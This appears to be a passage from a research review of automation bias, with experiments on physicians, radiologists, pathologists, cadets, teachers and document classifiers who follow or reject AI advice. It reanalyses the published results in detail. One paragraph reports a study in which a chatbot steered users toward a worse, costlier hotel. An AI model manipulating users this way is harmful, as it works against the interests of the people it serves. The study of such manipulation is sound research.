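Over all the meals, 57% of answers were right with forcing and 56% without it, which is not a significant difference. Since forcing helped so much when the AI was wrong but so little overall, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages.

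*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings, such as signs of a disease, was present. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Eleven radiologists saw its ratings straight away, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer.

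The triangles clearly influenced radiologists who saw them from the start. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below the 60% cut-off and 48% of those just above it, though the evidence in the X-rays is unlikely to have changed that much between 59% and 60%. The jump was smaller for radiologists who answered first, from 25% to 40%.

The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the findings that experts tend to agree about, where the correct answer is most certain.

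| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's ratings immediately | 62% | 96% |
| Answered first | 66% | 94% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the ratings rejected more of the wrong labels, but also more of the right ones. Their d′ for telling wrong labels from right ones was 2.0, compared with 2.1 for those who saw the ratings immediately. Having to answer first apparently made them more willing to reject labels without changing how well they could tell which were wrong. Rejecting four percentage points more of the wrong labels and two more of the right ones increases the number of correct decisions only if more than a third of the labels are wrong, and the AI was wrong about 6% of the findings in the study as a whole. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they give no sign that having to answer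 first improves discrimination.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. If unassisted accuracy in the heart-sound experiment was 75%, participants who answered first gave up about three in ten of their correct answers in the last block.

Confidence may explain the difference, since committing to an answer helps people resist a wrong label only if they believe the answer. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual job, whereas the heart-sound participants rated their own listening skill at 3 out of 5 on average. People don't have to be experts to trust their own answers, as most of Dzindolet's students preferred theirs to those of a better aid. The order of events may also matter, because participants who answered first in the heart-sound experiment saw the label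 shortly before their final answer, while the other group heard the recording after the label, so the sound was fresher in their minds.

Two other recent results are discouraging, though both concern somewhat different tasks. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a worse hotel at a higher price. They followed its recommendations 72% of the time without any warning, 54% when a warning appeared at the relevant moment, and 63% when they also had to write a reply to the warning. The last rate was not significantly different from either of the others. The same paper cites Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who found that cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

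Asking for the physician's answer first may also lead the AI to repeat that answer if the AI sees it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI as a first or second opinion on diagnoses, compared 29 cases of each kind. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently, and in 48% when it gave a second opinion on the clinician's answer. A physician who takes that agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. The physician's answer could not influence the heart-sound aid because its labels were fixed in advance.

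### Pathologists and the 25% line

Experienced specialists sometimes abandon right answers too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. One form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

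In 38 cases, an expert whose first estimate was right ended up with the same wrong classification as the AI. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the share of all 560 estimates made with the AI. Those 560 include cases where such a reversal was impossible because the expert was already wrong or the AI was right. The chance that an expert abandoned a right answer when the AI was wrong must therefore have been higher than 7%.

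The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later without any help. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens.

With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had as long as they liked, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But of the 67 cases in which an expert's estimate crossed the 25% line to the AI's side, only 29 were corrections. An aid can improve estimates overall while moving more of them across a treatment or testing threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one.

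The 38 reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 each. Their average error was larger with the limit, at 28 points compared with 19 points without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also calculated how much weight the final estimates gave to the AI. The weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference could arise even if experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because an expert who ignored the AI and looked again would tend to land nearer to whichever of the two earlier figures was more accurate. The weight of 0.30 is still a concern, because it suggests that bad advice continued to pull estimates towards it.

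### What counts as successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that human oversight could count as successful if physicians using the aid do better than the aid alone, or if they do no worse than physicians alone. In each block of the heart-sound experiment, physicians using the aid met only one of these standards. In the first block, they did worse than the aid alone but apparently no worse than unassisted physicians. In the later blocks, they did better than the aid alone but worse than unassisted physicians.

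It makes more sense to choose the standard according to what the hospital would otherwise do than to accept meeting either one as success. A hospital that would otherwise let the aid decide alone should ask whether physicians improve on it, while one that would otherwise leave the decision to physicians should ask whether the aid makes them worse. If meeting either standard were enough, oversight would have succeeded in every block, even the last, where the aid did worse than a coin toss.

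For a hospital of the first kind, the gain depends on how often the aid breaks down. Physicians lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points when the aid was 90% reliable and raised it by 58 points when the aid was always wrong. If the aid were always in one of these two states, checking every label would improve overall accuracy only if the aid was broken more than about 13% of the time. Accuracy is not the only consideration, since missing a heart defect is usually worse than ordering a needless scan. But a hospital would not knowingly keep using an aid that failed so often.

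Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on this kind of checking. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws, where the Act placed medical devices. Article 14 doesn't set a required accuracy for people and the system together, so it doesn't settle which of the two standards to use.

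Most of the heart-sound participants failed to notice that the aid was malfunctioning. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions, with tools that track changes such as shifts in how common a condition appears to be. That check might well have missed this malfunction, since the aid classified between five and seven in ten hearts as abnormal throughout.

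A better warning sign would have been how often the aid disagreed with physicians' first answers. For physicians who are right 75% of the time, disagreement would have risen from 30% in the first block to 75% in the last. One physician, with ten recordings per block, could attribute the increase to bad luck or bad hearing, but a hospital that pooled the answers of 24 physicians would have 240 recordings per block and would almost certainly notice it. Hospitals can measure disagreement this way only if physicians answer before seeing the label. Cognitive forcing may therefore help a hospital discover that an aid is failing, even if it does little for a physician deciding about one patient.

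## Physicians and wrong patient labels contradicted by treatment results

Physicians often get some feedback on an aid's labels, but less than participants in the ship experiments did. A physician who treats a patient because an aid labelled them likely to respond will see whether the patient recovers, but not whether they would have recovered without treatment. A single recovery is therefore very weak evidence that the label was correct. To check the aid's labels, the physician has to compare groups of patients, and the available comparisons depend on which patients they chose to treat.

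### Sixty patients with an invented disease

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could learn from treatment results that an AI's labels were meaningless. Through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, they recruited 120 people who said they were physicians, then excluded 15 who failed a check question. The remaining 105 averaged 13 years' experience.

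Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly" sensitive. The instructions warned that the drug was still unproven and did not explain how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

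The label was actually unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. For the second experiment, Vinas and colleagues recruited 121 other physicians and excluded three. This time 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Share treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
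|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high" patients | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low" patients | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high" patients | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low" patients | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians treated patients labeled "high" far more often than those labeled "low" and thought the drug worked better for them. Their ratings of the drug were almost the same in both experiments, even though it worked in only one. In both, 70% of treated patients recovered, so many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated patients. That would explain ratings just under 70 for "high" patients, but not ratings around 50 for "low" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

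Physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's classification, at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels detectably more. This may be partly because physicians rated the AI after seeing all 60 patients, while their treatment choices included any they made earlier when they still believed the labels.

In the first experiment, the average physician left 13 "low" patients untreated, and six or seven fewer patients recovered as a result. Vinas and colleagues describe no budget or side effects, so even a physician who believed the labels had a good reason to treat everyone. But withholding an unproven drug from some patients also lets a physician find out whether it works.

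### How a meaningless label can look right

Suppose a physician in the first experiment treats 24 of the 30 "high" patients and 15 of the 30 "low" ones. The expected recoveries are:

| Label | Among treated patients | Among untreated patients | Among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 16.8 of 24 (70%) | 1.2 of 6 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| "Low" | 10.5 of 15 (70%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13.5 of 30 (45%) |

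More "high" patients recover only because more of them received the drug. A physician can see this by comparing treated patients across the two labels, who recover at the same rate. But a physician who only counts recoveries under each label will think the AI was right and have a reason to keep giving the drug to more "high" patients, which maintains the difference in recoveries.

At the physicians' actual treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients would have recovered. These figures are close to the ratings of 69.5 and 51, so physicians may have been reporting roughly how many patients of each type got better. That can't explain the ratings in the second experiment, which differed by 20 points even though about 70% of both types recovered whatever the physician did. However, the number of patients who took the drug and then recovered did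 differ, with about 16 "high" patients and 8 "low" ones.

A hospital that monitors an aid's accuracy can be misled in a similar way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model then separates the two groups even better than before.

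The labels in the worked example would also pass such a check. They predict recovery when physicians treat "high" patients more often, but would not predict it if everyone received the drug.

### Belief, selective testing and the causal illusion

Vinas and colleagues suggest that three processes may be involved. Automation bias would lead physicians to believe the label without checking it against the recoveries. In selective testing, physicians give the drug mainly to patients they expect to benefit, which produces lopsided evidence. The causal illusion is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated.

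In their review *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) explain that this illusion is stronger when the supposed cause and the outcome are both frequent, because they then coincide often. To judge a drug correctly, a person has to calculate

Δ*p* = share who recover with the drug − share who recover without it

This is 0.5 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. If most patients would recover anyway, someone who gives most of them a useless drug sees many treated patients recover and has few untreated ones for comparison.

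Selective testing alone doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion. A physician who compared success rates of 70% and 70% would get the right answer even with 24 patients in one group and 15 in the other. Selective testing misleads people who count successes, or who leave one group so small that there is almost nothing to compare. In *Constructivist Coding*, learning from selective feedback did not impair people's decisions, apparently because they reconstructed their experience using general knowledge of the task. But physicians had little such knowledge of an invented disease, apart from the AI's labels.

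False impressions can also fade when people choose what to sample. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The early draws were lopsided, which was meant to make one bag seem better. The bias toward that bag faded when people were trying to win money but lasted when they were trying to avoid losses.

The physicians' results don't distinguish the effect of believing the label from the effect of selective testing, because the physicians chose whom to treat. Those who treated more "low" patients rated the drug as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Treating more of these patients may have raised the ratings, or physicians who doubted the labels may have treated "low" patients more often and expected more from the drug.

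### What the earlier experiments add

An earlier study provides better evidence that the label itself had an effect. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) gave 99 internet users a similar task without attributing the labels to an AI. They told some participants that the drug budget was tight and others that it was ample, though both groups could afford to treat everyone. Participants with a tight budget treated "barely sensitive" patients much less often than "highly sensitive" ones. Those with an ample budget treated the two types at similar rates but still thought the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients.

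The published test statistics imply that the gap in treatment rates was about a sixth as large with an ample budget as with a tight one, while the gap in effectiveness ratings was about half as large. The two gaps should have shrunk by roughly the same proportion if the ratings had depended only on how often people treated each type, so the label seems to have also influenced the ratings directly.

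A second experiment in 2025 had 170 psychology students treat patients with a drug that did not work. It separates the explanations less well because the students treated "non-sensitive" patients less often even when they had an ample budget. Like the physicians, they rated the drug's effectiveness well above zero, and higher for patients with the favourable label.

Medical training evidently did not prevent either mistake, but the experiments don't show whether it reduced them, because the physicians and the lay participants did different versions of the task. None of the four experiments compared an AI's label with the same label from a person. The lay participants followed labels that were not attributed to an AI, so "automation bias" may be too specific a name for what the physicians did.

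Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, found no sign that prior beliefs directly affect how people rate a drug's effectiveness. They asked 51 internet users to decide whether to give a drug to each of 100 patients. The drug was useless, as 80% of patients recovered with or without it. The researchers told half the users that eight out of ten earlier patients had recovered after taking the drug, and the other half that eight out of ten had recovered without it. The first group gave the drug to 74% of patients and rated its effectiveness at 65 out of 100, while the second gave it to 45% and rated it at 45. Once the researchers accounted for how often people gave the drug, the initial information made no further difference to the ratings.

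In a second experiment, 114 people only watched, and the experimenters decided whether 80% or 50% of the patients received the drug. The initial information no longer had a detectable effect on ratings, but people who saw more treated patients still rated the drug higher. These results support the explanation that combines selective testing with the causal illusion. They also show that people can overrate a useless drug without any labels.

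These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2025 study. People may find it easier to set aside one sentence about a drug than a label that appears with every patient. Vinas and colleagues also asked for both ratings on the same screen, which may have encouraged people to give different answers. A better test would show physicians labelled patients while the experimenters gave the drug equally often to both types. If physicians still thought it worked better for "high" patients, selective testing could not be the reason.

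### How strongly did physicians believe in the useless drug?

The ratings in the second experiment probably exaggerate the illusion. The scale ran from 0 to 100, so physicians could not answer that the drug did harm, and anyone who answered at random would average 50. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, asked people whether a light caused electric shocks when the two were unrelated. The average answer was 57 on a similar scale and 39 on one that ran from −100 to 100. When the light and the shocks were each present only half the time, the averages were 43 and 17. The illusion was smaller on the two-way scale but didn't disappear. The one-way scale probably doesn't explain why physicians gave different ratings for the two types of patient, since they used it for both.

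When the light and the shocks were each present half the time, participants estimated that a shock followed 53% of the time when the light was on and 47% when it was off. Both estimates were close to the true figure of 50%, but participants tended to think that the light caused shocks. Vinas and colleagues didn't ask physicians to estimate recovery rates, so the physicians may have noticed the evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) calls the physicians' mistake "professional laziness" and reports that they had seen evidence that patients had not healed. But most of the patients recovered, which made the useless drug look effective.

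### Was it reasonable to follow the label?

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been sensible. Physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and in ordinary practice they have good reason to follow classification systems that others have tested. This is a strong defence of the physicians' first few decisions. But by the end of the first experiment, the average physician had treated about 27 "high" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 "low" patients, of whom 12 recovered. Comparing the two groups would have shown that they recovered at about the same rate.

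How far this should have changed a physician's mind depends on what they took "lowly sensitive" to mean. Suppose they began 90% sure that the label was right, and thought it meant that 40% of treated "low" patients would recover instead of 70%. Seeing 12 of 17 recover is about 26 times as likely if the true rate is 70%:

(0.7/0.4)¹² × (0.3/0.6)⁵ ≈ 26

Their confidence in the label should then fall from 90% to about 26%. But if they took it to mean 55% would recover, the same results should lower their confidence only to 79%. A physician who trusted the AI at the start could therefore reasonably still think the two types of patient differed modestly.

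The belief that the drug worked is much harder to defend in the second experiment. The average physician saw about 24 of 35 treated patients recover, and 18 of 25 untreated ones. If the drug had been as effective as in the first experiment, only about five of the untreated patients would have recovered. The instructions had also told physicians that the drug was unproven, so they had less reason to assume it worked.

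Training can help people make this comparison. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes a workshop that taught adolescents to consider how often an outcome occurs without its supposed cause. Those who attended developed weaker causal illusions in a later task, partly because they tried the supposed cause less often and so saw more cases without it. Explaining an experiment's design may not be enough. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that telling participants that patients had been randomly assigned to receive a drug or not did not weaken the illusion.

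Checking the label is easier in practice than checking the drug. A physician can test whether "high" patients respond better by treating enough patients of both types and comparing how many recover. Testing whether the drug works also requires comparable patients who don't receive it, and withholding it may be unethical.

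## Identifying aircraft: advice from a machine and advice from a person

The physicians who followed a meaningless AI label might have followed it just as readily if a colleague had assigned it. To find out whether people treat a machine's advice differently, experimenters have to give the same advice and attribute it sometimes to a machine and sometimes to a person. Automation bias would lead people to accept too much of a machine's advice, while algorithm aversion would lead them to reject advice because it came from a machine, even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. Most of Dzindolet's students preferred their own answers to those of a better aid, either because they were averse to algorithms or because they would have preferred their own answers to anybody's.

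### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, and then identified ten more in seven or ten seconds each. Of these ten, the first five had their features partly hidden, and the other five were harder.

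After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. They called these descriptions high and low confidence, but unlike a numerical confidence figure, the descriptions contained no information about the particular aircraft. The experimenters also chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so even advisers described as extensively tested were right only about half the time.

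Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When there are two options and the advice is right half the time, it contradicts half of a person's first answers, however skilled that person is. So if participants switched only when the adviser contradicted them, they deferred in about 46% of disagreements.

The adviser's identity made little difference. People switched answers most often for an extensively tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points for either adviser. In one of Horowitz and Kahn's regressions, AI advice is associated with 4.5 points more switching, but the comparison group seems to include the rounds without advice, when nobody could switch, which alone would produce a gap of about that size.

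Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence, which is probably a better label for it than skill. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and scores were only slightly more spread out than guessing would produce. A perfect score was therefore largely luck, but it may have made people more willing to stand by their answers.

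### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate what they understand (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They combined scores for each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their fitted model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. They conclude that people with the least background are slightly averse to algorithms, those with a moderate background are prone to automation bias, and those with the most rely on AI more appropriately.

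The fall in switching at high levels of experience is less certain than the rise before it. According to the published coefficients, the curve predicts the 16% at an index of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where it predicts about 19%. The curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them the model predicts more switching with more experience. The unadjusted averages, however, peak near the middle of the sample, which fits the theory better.

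A switching rate also can't show whether reliance is appropriate, because people who switch in 16% of rounds may be correcting their errors or abandoning right answers. A better measure is the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Among participants who did poorly in practice, this share was about 50% for those with little AI background, which is what random switching would produce if their first answers were guesses. It was nearly 70% for those with the most background. This difference is stronger evidence than the curve of a link between AI experience and the ability to tell good advice from bad, although few participants had that much experience.

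### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, did the same task for *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers compared them with the 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table shows how often each group switched.

| Adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
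| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested, AI or human | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing, AI or human | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's summary statistics show overall switching rates about twice as high, at 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, so comparisons between the groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Cadets switched little more than half as often as the public, whether the advice came from an AI or a person, so their resistance to advice was not specific to machines. They also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of better calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the only information they had about an adviser's reliability, although in this experiment the description did not predict how reliable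 the adviser was.

To separate automation bias from algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and failing to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. In effect, they used the two terms to mean over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI, whatever the cause.

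| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the other group but no less averse to algorithms. They also conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups.

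The conclusion about automation bias is well supported. The percentages in the table combine rounds where the advice was right with rounds where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and background in and beliefs about AI. These figures understate the difference, because more of the cadets' initial answers were right. If both groups' initial answers were as accurate as their practice answers, the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11%.

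The aversion figures are much less trustworthy. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The AI would have been right in about 258 of them. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, the AI's advice contradicted the first answer in only about 59 of those 258 rounds, yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. Most of these must be cases in which a cadet's first answer was right, the AI's advice matched that answer, and the cadet kept it.

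The same figures may mean that the cadets were better than the public at telling right advice from wrong, not just less willing to switch. Their first answers were wrong about half as often as the public's, so they had about half as many errors to correct. But they switched to right advice about as often as the public did, so they seem to have accepted roughly twice the share of the corrections they needed. They also rejected more wrong advice. However, these counts imply that the public followed wrong AI advice nearly twice as often as right advice. That would be strange for people who were mostly guessing, so the counts may contain an error.

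Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. Their historical example of algorithm aversion, the *Vincennes*, doesn't show aversion either, because Aegis never labelled Flight 655 an airliner, so the crew had no such label to reject.

### Training or selection

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions with machines. The cadets in the experiment knew more about AI than the public sample and had less faith in its accuracy. In the public sample, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was 7 points smaller. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching improved the cadets' judgment, though they say they cannot prove it.

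The results offer little evidence that AI training in particular helps people resist wrong advice. In the adjusted comparison, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Lessons about algorithms also would not easily explain the cadets' resistance to human analysts.

A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at identifying the aircraft, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to abandon it. The comparison adjusts for practice scores, but the five two-choice practice rounds measure skill so poorly that the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in skill. Any advantage the cadets had could come from their training, from West Point's selection of applicants, or from trying harder at a task their course director had asked them to do.

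The groups differed in other ways too. The public sample took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Testing cadets when they arrive and again after their training would separate the effects of selection and training much better, especially if a similar group of civilian students took both tests.

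### The same advice under two names

Neither group in the aircraft experiments responded very differently to advice from machines and advice from people. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a different task. The researchers showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, and asked which were which. Each face came with a prediction that was right half the time. Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and others were told they came from humans. Participants were 66% accurate with the AI guidance and 67% accurate with the human guidance. The researchers' baseline for people without guidance, taken from an earlier study, was also 67%.

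Participants agreed with the guidance much more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that people used it strategically. But people who ignore the guidance will also agree with it more often when it is right, if they can classify aircraft better than chance. The table compares the participants with someone who is 67% accurate and ignores the guidance.

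| | Agreed with right guidance | Agreed with wrong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores guidance | 26.8 of 40 | 13.2 of 40 |
| AI guidance | 30.5 of 40 | 17.9 of 40 |
| Human guidance | 30.2 of 40 | 16.7 of 40 |

Both kinds of guidance made participants more willing to accept the label, by about as much when the guidance was wrong as when it was right. They therefore showed no sign of knowing when to accept it.

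Among people given AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The researchers found no significant relationship among those given human guidance, and suggest that AI may have a special ability to bias people. This suggestion is premature, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The effect also appeared on only one of the two scales that measured attitudes to AI.

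The best evidence that an AI label can change how people treat the same advice comes from teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work each. Teachers saw which of the student's five answers were correct, along with a mark of 5 out of 10 that the experimenters attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved 2, so the mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers were then asked what mark they would give.

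| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average error left after a harsh mark | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Average error left after a lenient mark | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who accepted the 5 would be off by 3 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error left after a harsh mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. The unadjusted difference in the table is 14%. They detected no effect for lenient marks, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When they analysed all the teachers together, they did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

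In the aircraft task, a person could reasonably think that one kind of adviser was more accurate than the other. The teachers had no such reason to care who had given the mark, since they could work out the right one by counting, just as Skitka's students could check accurate gauges. But the mark's stated source had only a small effect compared with the error that remained whichever source was named. Every group saw a suggested mark, so we cannot tell how much of that error came from the suggestion and how much from the teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

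Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent, so teachers change it less. Their data don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, although the gap was smaller for harsh ones. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. The AI label still weakened their corrections of harsh marks. This effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though their differences from other teachers were uncertain. If the differences are real, being comfortable with technology doesn't make people better at catching its mistakes.

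### When a person and a machine disagree

Operators sometimes get advice from a machine and a person at once. If there are two equally common classes and everyone's errors are independent, the operator can weigh the two answers by multiplying the odds that each source is right, for the sources that agree. Suppose a machine that is 90% reliable reports an enemy, while a colleague who is 80% reliable and an operator who is 75% reliable both think the aircraft is friendly. The odds are 9 to 1 for the machine, 4 to 1 for the colleague and 3 to 1 for the operator. Together, the two people's odds are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so "friendly" is favored by 12 to 9. The machine has a 43% chance of being right, even though it is the most reliable of the three.

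*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) describes an X-ray screening experiment in which participants received advice at the same time from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They made too little use of both. Some of this apparent neglect might have been reasonable when the advisers disagreed, depending on how reliable each was. If two advisers are equally reliable, their conflicting advice cancels out and the operator should keep their own answer.

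Among participants who used the advice, those who liked the automation more than the person came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking one adviser more nor trusting one more was a significant predictor of whose advice participants followed. They may have relied first on their feelings about machines and people and later on what they had seen of each adviser, but the result doesn't show that they had learned which adviser was better.

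Workload and danger may also affect whom people trust. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 126 undergraduates had to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a person recommended different ones. Participants trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and trusted the person more as the route seemed riskier. People with a generally trusting disposition trusted both advisers more.

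The effect of workload is surprising, because people usually worry that busy operators will rely on a machine too much. But here too, a busy operator may trust the tool less than before and still follow it, because checking the person's reasons would take time. If the changes in trust did affect their choices, operators would favour the human adviser most when they were busy and in danger, which would help only if that person was the better judge of the route.

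## Reviewers who correct labels already filled in

The advisers in the aircraft task gave an opinion and left the answer to the operator. In much office work, software fills in the answer, and a reviewer has to change it if it is wrong. Accepting a label is then often less work than rejecting it, so reviewers may have a reason to accept labels that is unrelated to the evidence.

### Deciding which documents are secret

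At Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, technical experts called derivative classifiers check documents against an official guide to decide whether they contain classified information. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested how software suggestions affect these decisions. In the first experiment, 14 reviewers each read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, 16 of them classified. Half the paragraphs came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

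Reviewers' d′ for telling classified paragraphs from unclassified ones was higher with correct suggestions than with none, and lower with incorrect ones. This shows that the suggestions influenced them, but not that they read the paragraphs better or worse. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 without help and moves their criterion half a standard deviation towards whatever the software suggests. If d′ is measured separately for the two kinds of suggestion, it will be 2.5 on paragraphs with correct suggestions and 0.5 on those with incorrect ones.

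For security reasons, the researchers published only changes in accuracy. When a machine-learning model that showed a score and highlighted key terms wrongly suggested "unclassified", reviewers detected 25% fewer classified paragraphs than at baseline. When a rule-based model made the same mistake without any explanation, detection did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more likely to follow a wrong suggestion that comes with more information. That is plausible, but each figure seems to be based on only about 28 judgements, and the researchers report no significant difference between the two models' errors.

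When the software wrongly marked an unclassified paragraph as classified, reviewers who correctly disagreed took longer than they did without a suggestion, probably because they reread the paragraph. Correct suggestions saved no time on such short texts.

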